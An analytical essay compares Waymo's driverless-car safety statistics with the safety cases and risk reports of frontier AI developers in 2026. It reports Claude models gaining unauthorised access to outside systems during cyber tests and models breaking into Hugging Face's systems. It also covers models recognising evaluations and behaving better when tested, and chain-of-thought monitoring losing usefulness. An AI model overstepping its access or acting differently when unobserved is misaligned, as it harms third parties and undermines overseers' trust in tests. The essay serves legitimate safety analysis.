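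The percentage reductions depend heavily on how often people crash in each city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, but its own rate was slightly higher in San Francisco, at 0.67 per million miles against 0.56 in Phoenix. The percentage reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human crash rate there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

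Waymo did the analysis itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found something similar when it studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The rate of all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's.

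IIHS still relied on Waymo for mileage figures, which companies do not have to report. Other robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo's figures are good evidence about Waymo, but not about driverless cars in general.

### What the figures leave out

Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as when a robotaxi forces a cyclist to swerve or drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police records leave out human drivers in the same position. And Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

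The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that constant changes to the cars make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that splitting them by version would leave too few for useful statistics. Both are right, because a car company seldom has a large sample from the system it is about to release.

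We can conclude very little about deaths from these figures. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. If driverless cars had none over that distance, that would only just show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human one. If they had one, their true rate could still be up to 1.6 times the human rate at the same confidence level. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The crash isn't evidence against Waymo's driving, but it has to be included in any count made regardless of fault.

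Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. It reports them together with serious injuries, but fatal crashes would make up only about 1 in 20 of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers, so the 95% reduction is mostly in injuries. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it cannot reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.

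Before Waymo releases new software, it decides whether its cars are safe enough by applying its own approval rules and a safety case, whose top claim is that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". It compares the cars with human drivers afterwards to check whether that judgement was right.

### The closed lanes of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a part of Route 101 south of San Francisco that was closed for construction. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) also reports that a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic that month.

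On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the DMV as calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 areas. Waymo kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

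This was the second such pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had stopped freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars to correct the problem, and gradually resumed them from late July. Sataua reports that, according to the DMV, Waymo's cars kept driving into active construction zones despite the changes.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the November incidents and that its cars hit nothing. That can be true even if what the DMV said is also true. The 82% figure compares driving on city streets, so it isn't evidence about freeways. Even on city streets, a car that entered a closed lane without hitting anyone wouldn't add to the crash count.

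People drive into closed lanes too, and the DMV's statement gives no human rate for comparison. But a careful driver would be unlikely to do it repeatedly after a warning, and three careful drivers would be unlikely to do it at the same closure. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, much as the payments agent might repeat one misreading across 300 invoices. The DMV asked Waymo for evidence that its cars could recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely, rather than for a lower crash rate. Two of Britain's draft principles require something similar.

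### Koopman's objection and the cost of delay

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written books on driverless car safety, argues that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he says that "risk hot-spots" also affect whether people accept the technology. He names three kinds: transferring risk from some people to others, driving negligently, and behaving in ways that degrade trust.

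An average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose Waymo's cars had the same trouble with roadworks on city streets and had injured 50 road workers in 50 extra crashes. Waymo's total would rise from 183 injury crashes to 233, and the company could still truthfully report 77% fewer than human drivers. The workers would have gained little from the crashes avoided elsewhere. So far, the published figures for the groups most at risk are reassuring, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists, but Waymo has no separate category for road workers.

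Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed that negligence law hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver. A court does not excuse someone who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian just because they had driven well for 20 years. It is hard to see why a good record should excuse a company whose software does the same.

The robotaxi company Cruise shows how much trust can matter. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business just over a year later.

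The main reply to Koopman is that delaying release until cars are better also leads to deaths. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The Department for Transport makes a similar argument against setting a standard above careful and competent driving.

As a rough calculation, suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of American driving and had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. They would save about 800 lives a year, so waiting five years for a better car would mean about 4,000 more deaths. But suppose the early cars' mistakes caused a public backlash that delayed a later car with 80% fewer deaths. That car would save 3,200 lives a year, so a delay of 15 months would cancel the whole benefit of starting early. The argument for early release therefore has to include a forecast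 of how people will react to failures. Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand.

The delay argument is strong for Waymo's city service, where stopping the cars would probably lead to more injuries, but weak for its freeway service, where Waymo has not yet shown that its cars are safer than human drivers. California had options between accepting every failure and banning the cars, and its order was sensible.

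### Where the comparison stops working

Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers because people already do the same job, and Americans alone drive about 3 trillion miles a year. Replying to RAND's estimates in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) pointed out that the driverless cars must still face "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the people. A company could compare the payments agent with its clerks in this way. But if an AI system designs a living cell that no biologist could design, there is no human error rate for that work. A regulator might compare the results with those of older methods, but that would not show how often the new method goes wrong.

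Driving also causes many small harms for each large one. Americans reported about 70 road injuries for every death in 2013, so we would probably learn from injuries that a driverless car was dangerous long before it had killed enough people to compare death rates. Small harms are a useful warning only if they have similar causes to the large ones. An AI adviser that hid its aims might make fewer everyday mistakes than any human official, and its low error rate would then be no guide to how dangerous it was.

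The statistics also treat crashes as mostly independent, so that one in Phoenix does not make another in Los Angeles more likely. Shared software can break that assumption. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new way for driverless cars to crash. If a fleet had a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 1,000 people, such attacks would cause an average of ten deaths a year. But the fleet would have about a 90% chance of getting through its first decade without an attack, and its record per mile could look excellent for that whole decade.

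A harm that can happen only once, such as human extinction, has no rate to compare. No careful and competent person has been able to cause it in the ordinary course of a job, so asking an AI system to be as safe as that person sets no limit on the risk. People put up with a known rate of road deaths partly because the survivors can still change the cars, the roads and the law.

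## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI models

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, cannot wait for an accident record like Waymo's, so they publish written arguments instead. Some are safety cases, like those for British nuclear plants and military aircraft. Others are risk reports, in which a company estimates how dangerous its models are and explains its reasons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since made safety cases part of their safety policies, according to Feakins and colleagues.

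### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, sorts arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would prevent it from causing one even if it tried (control), that people can trust it not to try (trustworthiness), or that another AI system, which people already have good reason to trust, judges it safe (deference).

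Suppose an electricity company wants a model to write software for its grid. To argue inability, the developer could show that the model fails to break into networks much weaker than the grid's. To argue control, the developer would describe the limits on what the model can access, and how people and other software check its work before anyone uses it. To argue trustworthiness, the developer would need evidence about how it trained the model and how the model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. Under deference, a trusted AI would examine the model, and the company would rely on its verdict.

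Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the arguments in roughly that order as models improved. Inability is the easiest to test, but it is also the first to fail. Control works only while the safeguards are strong enough to contain the model. Trustworthiness could in principle hold for a model of any ability, but someone has to tell an honest model from a skilful liar. Deference relies on an AI to vouch for safety, and people would first have to establish that AI's honesty by one of the other arguments.

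### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's reports let readers follow one company's claims over time. In a pilot report for the company, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The two main models in the August report are Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an apparently stronger model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

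The top claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* is its rating of "low", which it supports with eight other claims. The report uses "pervasive" misalignment to mean bad aims that a model has in all situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment to mean bad aims that appear only in some.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act without being noticed | Unlikely |
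| Expected harm from misalignment already found | Low |
| Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found | Low |
| Safeguards would deal with catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would deal with catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
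| The analysis of possible threats is good enough | Asserted, with no likelihood |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody builds in deliberately | Low |

The report's claims use three of the four kinds of argument. The first claim is about inability, the next three are mostly about trustworthiness, and the two on safeguards are about control. The report also has a little of the fourth kind, deference, since it includes Claude's review of the assessment, and Claude is the family of models being assessed.

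Anthropic bases its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the new models' behaviour each lead it to judge such misalignment unlikely. It concludes only that misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" from experiments in which researchers deliberately designed bad training, and from a study of the training that the new models had. None of the four is enough alone to support "very unlikely", so the claim depends heavily on how they combine.

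For illustration, let "unlikely" mean a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, starting each time from even odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25 to 1, and a 35% chance is odds of about 0.54 to 1. If the four lines of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

> 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.018, a chance of about 1.8%

That deserves to be called very unlikely. But if all four lines of evidence depend on the same assumption, for example that earlier models behaved as well in use as they did in tests, they may largely repeat one another, and the chance would then stay near 20%. Safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to deal with this kind of misalignment. If that means 65%, the chance that a model has it and the safeguards would fail is 0.6% if the evidence is independent and 7% if it largely overlaps. These figures are invented, and such a failure might still not end in catastrophe. But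 the calculation shows how much the top claim depends on the independence of the evidence, which is much harder to judge than any single test.

Anthropic lists the main ways the argument could be wrong. Models may be better at acting unnoticed than Anthropic believes, their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A list like this would have helped readers of the Nimrod's safety case. But Anthropic gives no number for "low", so nobody could ever show that it had used the word wrongly.

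### What the outside reviewers found

METR, which evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its most detailed criticism is of Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026*, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6.

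METR (2026) found that the survey gave little information about the risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. METR added that the argument missed the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, long before it automated the work completely.

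METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. So the conclusion was probably right, but the argument Anthropic published gave readers little reason to believe it. This is a problem for judging a company by whether its claims turn out to be true, because a weak argument can keep leading to true conclusions until a model arrives for which the conclusion is false.

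METR reviewed the August report in two stages. For the first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

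The second stage gave METR much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is substantial because companies use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards or new evidence. The review came 16 weeks after the date the report describes, a long time in this industry.

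Outsiders cannot settle it for themselves. METR discloses in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to state its conclusions and disclose the redactions, which is much better than silence. But the public still has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, much as it once had to trust QinetiQ's review of the Nimrod safety case, although METR, unlike QinetiQ, has plainly read the documents.

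Anthropic also has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which may request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and says that in the Trust's position he would at least request one next time.

### Safeguards that cover less than the claim

A control argument must show that a safeguard works and that it is switched on wherever the danger is. Anthropic screens conversations with programs called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The August report disclosed that these classifiers did not run on chats with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which got most of the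 press coverage.

Such gaps can let through more dangerous requests than the filter's own errors do. If a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests, 1% get past it. If it also fails to run on a tenth of all conversations, and dangerous requests are spread evenly, almost 11% get past. Improving the filter from 99% to 99.9% would lower that figure only to about 10%. The real figure would be smaller if contractors are much less likely than the public to ask for a weapon, as they may be. But even thorough tests of the filter may not reveal that it isn't running on some conversations.

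A safety claim can also be worded more broadly than its evidence supports. Anthropic published a separate risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on 7 April 2026 and corrected it three days later. In the changelog, the company clarified that some paragraphs concerned only risks from failures like those it had already found in the model, rather than all future alignment risks, and that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Both corrections narrowed the company's claims. Publishing them was good practice, but a complete safety claim would have stated these limits from the start.

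### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Anthropic's reports mostly assess models that already exist. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the safety argument earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

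Before the guidelines came out, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after that.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes proposals that require a document covering how training might produce misaligned behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during training. Staff would check training data and look for tasks that a model can score well on by cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour to them. The company would keep unalterable records of what its models do, so that investigators can rely on them.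 Training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent with their own estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The document goes to senior reviewers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies can read it, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. A senior leader is accountable for the safety case, with consequences for their performance review. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

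Giving each reviewer a veto is better than requiring a majority vote. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops the run is 87.5%. If two had to agree, it would be 50%. The advantage shrinks when the reviewers read the same summary or share an interest in finishing the run. All three of these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, so they may share that interest.

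The written dissent has the same appeal as the idea of a separate team arguing that the Nimrod was unsafe, but it also needs people who feel free to write it. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI dismissed them and that the way it did so has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's programme on safety cases. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the letter gives only their side. But people who expect to be punished for a dissent will tend to write a mild one, whatever the guidelines require. An outside reviewer would have less to fear but might also have less access.

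OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. The guidelines set out a review procedure and identify who may stop a run, but they don't specify how much risk should lead to a stop.

### How claims of inability expire

A month after GPT-6 Astra's developer laid out those procedures, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was preparing to test the strongest models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for a model to find.

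AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models took over the network in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of these runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

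The result has limits because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. A company with alert security staff would be harder to attack. But these limits don't make an inability claim sound, because GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not show how its successors would perform.

Such failures are weak evidence even about the model that produced them. If a model fails 10 times out of 10, its true chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and a determined attacker can try far more than 10 times. People may also find better ways to use the model after the test, so that it succeeds where it once failed. A developer who wants to argue that a model can't do a dangerous task therefore needs a margin, such as evidence that the model fails at much easier tasks.

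Another evaluator, Irregular, compared the same two models on its own sets of challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its findings show how much the results depend on the choice of test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | No successes | Every completed run |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
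| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

A developer could still claim from the elite challenges that GPT-6 Astra is unable to do the hardest work, but not from Zero Energy. The older model's scores also cast some doubt on the difficulty labels, because it did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Tasks that people rate as harder are not always harder for a model, so it is risky to infer that a model that fails an "easy" test must fail a "hard" one.

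Tests are sometimes too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly, but could not find one and said it would need more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. That judgment is a reasonable forecast, but it no longer rests on a demonstration that the model tried and failed.

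Lee and colleagues trace the problem to developers discovering what an AI model can do after training it, rather than designing it to a specification as engineers design an aircraft. A customer may not know when the supplier has changed the model, so a safety case can become invalid without anyone who relies on it noticing.

OpenAI has handled this by preparing for a capability level that its tests have not ruled out. This is the safer approach, because uncertainty then leads to more caution. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out Critical.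 It has since concluded that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold, and Constantin reports that AISI's results support that view.

Once a company accepts that rating, it can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm, so its case for release has to rest mainly on safeguards. Claims about safeguards can also stop being true as models change. Many monitors depend on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues, this reasoning had become less useful for monitoring in Astra-class models, and Korbak worked on finding out why before he left OpenAI. The generation of models that ended the inability argument was therefore also weakening part of the case for safeguards.

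### When the test reached the real world

Evaluators who want to measure a model's full ability must switch off its safeguards, which is responsible only if the test environment is sealed. Some test environments used in 2026 were not sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

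AISI also reported a separate incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, and OpenAI investigated how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Claude models had been told that nothing around them was real. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

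The incidents also make ordinary tests harder to interpret. The models behaved badly at least partly because they mistook a real situation for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Developers who put models through millions of simulations may be teaching them that situations that look real are probably simulated.

Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one. The company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of tests that it thought could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search left out a group of records from tests that also had access. Staff came across these records only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

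Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as bad. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search could have missed others. A search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. Finding four incidents in 481 million records also doesn't show that the behaviour is rare. In most of those records the model probably had no chance to reach anything outside, so they are little evidence of what it would do if it could.

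After these incidents, an evaluator who plans to test a dangerous ability needs a small safety case for the test itself. It would have to show that somebody has checked the connection instead of relying on the description of it in the model's instructions.

### What the tests measure

Even a test that has been kept secret can measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on its results on general tests, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it. Many tracked it closely. TruthfulQA, for instance, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a model can improve on it largely by knowing more. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including some that measure whether a model flatters its user, did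 not track capability closely.

This matters most for highly capable AI, because if a safety score rises with general ability, the strongest model will look the safest even though it may also be able to do the most damage. Such benchmarks still have some use, since a model that knows more misleads people by accident less often. But a buyer can't use them to judge whether a developer has done anything about deliberate deception.

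*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed 445 benchmarks and found more basic faults. Many had weaknesses in how they defined or measured their subject, and only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 82% is safer than one that scores 80% or whether the difference is due to chance.

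Models can often recognise tests, which is a more serious problem for claims that they are trustworthy. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 records of models at work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved at most things since then, and may have improved at this too.

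Another study found that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of this drop was probably a real improvement, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and that making the models less aware increased them.

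Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Out of 10,000 test tasks, only about 100 can reveal the problem, and there is a 90% chance that the model does nothing seriously wrong in any of them. The developer would then report with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, when it is actually 10 in 10,000. If another 10,000 tests of the same kind also came out clean, the developer would become more confident in this false claim.

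Developers can make tests more realistic, take test cases from actual use, or examine the model's internals for signs that it has recognised a test. Records of actual use are probably best for detecting common misbehaviour. They help less with a model that would misbehave only when it had an unusually good opportunity, because there may be no record of such an opportunity until it is too late.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

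In nuclear power and aviation, a public authority decides what is safe enough, even when its standard is as vague as "adequate protection". For frontier AI, the companies mostly decide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier survey, found that the companies' policies set their own conditions for halting development or release, which the companies can also revise. Anthropic, for example, updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between the February and August risk reports. Thresholds written for weaker models often need updating, and a change may be an improvement, but the company that has to stay below the thresholds also sets them.

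European and Californian rules still largely let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For each, the company must define measurable levels of risk, explain why its criteria are appropriate, and leave a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. The code gives no maximum probability for any of the four risks, and although the company makes the first judgment of what is acceptable, the EU's AI Office can question it and object.

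California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines harm more exactly. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks, and must follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But the Act sets no limit on how probable such an incident can be, so a company that published a high tolerance for risk and kept to it could comply.

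OpenAI wrote a single document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an explanation of how its existing practices match the new legal requirements, and says that its older policy remains the foundation. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. This leaves a gap because a company can keep its strongest model for its own research. Anthropic is doing so with Model 2, although it did include that model in its risk report.

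There is a fair argument for letting companies set the acceptable level of risk for now. Regulators know less about the models than developers do, nobody can measure the probabilities well, and a number fixed in law in 2025 might already be obsolete. Publishing a framework at least gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. The argument would be stronger if the frameworks stated the acceptable risk in numbers. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, it couldn't measure the risk of a reactor well either, but it published figures anyway so that people could dispute them.

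### Arguing from the finished model

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who know safety cases from older industries, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that these cases justify releasing a model on the grounds that tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. They point out that nobody approves an aircraft engine just because it passed its tests. Engineers can also explain the decisions that made it safe, from the first design onwards. In an AI safety case, those decisions would include what data to train the model on, and whether to adopt a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

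Feakins and colleagues give an example from a published template, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two. Such an argument would have to explain why a model that fails those particular tests could not succeed at some other attack, an inference that has repeatedly proved wrong for newer models. They also object to a suggestion that a developer's organisation and culture matter mainly for weaker systems. They think these matter more for stronger systems, because the less people understand a system, the more they depend on the care of those who run it.

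One reply is that AI developers have to rely more on tests. An engineer knows why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can yet work out from a set of training data how a model will behave. Clymer and colleagues also said that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Developers' practice has also changed. Anthropic's August report includes a claim about its training process, and OpenAI's guidelines ask for a safety case before a training run continues.

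The criticism was therefore more justified for the proposals of 2024 than for the documents of late 2026. However, if developers cannot predict behaviour from design, a section on design may fill a gap in the document without adding much evidence. Anthropic's wording suggests this, since the company draws only a conclusion of "somewhat unlikely" from the study of its training process.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce highly reliable safety cases if AI advances quickly. Feakins and colleagues report that he also thinks writing safety cases harms people's judgement, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His concern about judgement is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias in older industries.

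Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development, and that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases. People defended safety cases the same way after the Nimrod, and the same doubt applies, since bad ones are common. Greenblatt's worry also fits what METR found in February's report, where staff turned a missing answer into a "no", which was probably an honest mistake but favoured the convenient conclusion.

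Risk reports are a partial remedy, because a company that sets out to estimate the risk is freer to reach an unwelcome answer than one that sets out to show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic raised its risk rating in August, which it probably would not have done if it wanted only to reassure people. Axios also reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. The rating would be more informative if Anthropic had said beforehand what rating would make it stop.
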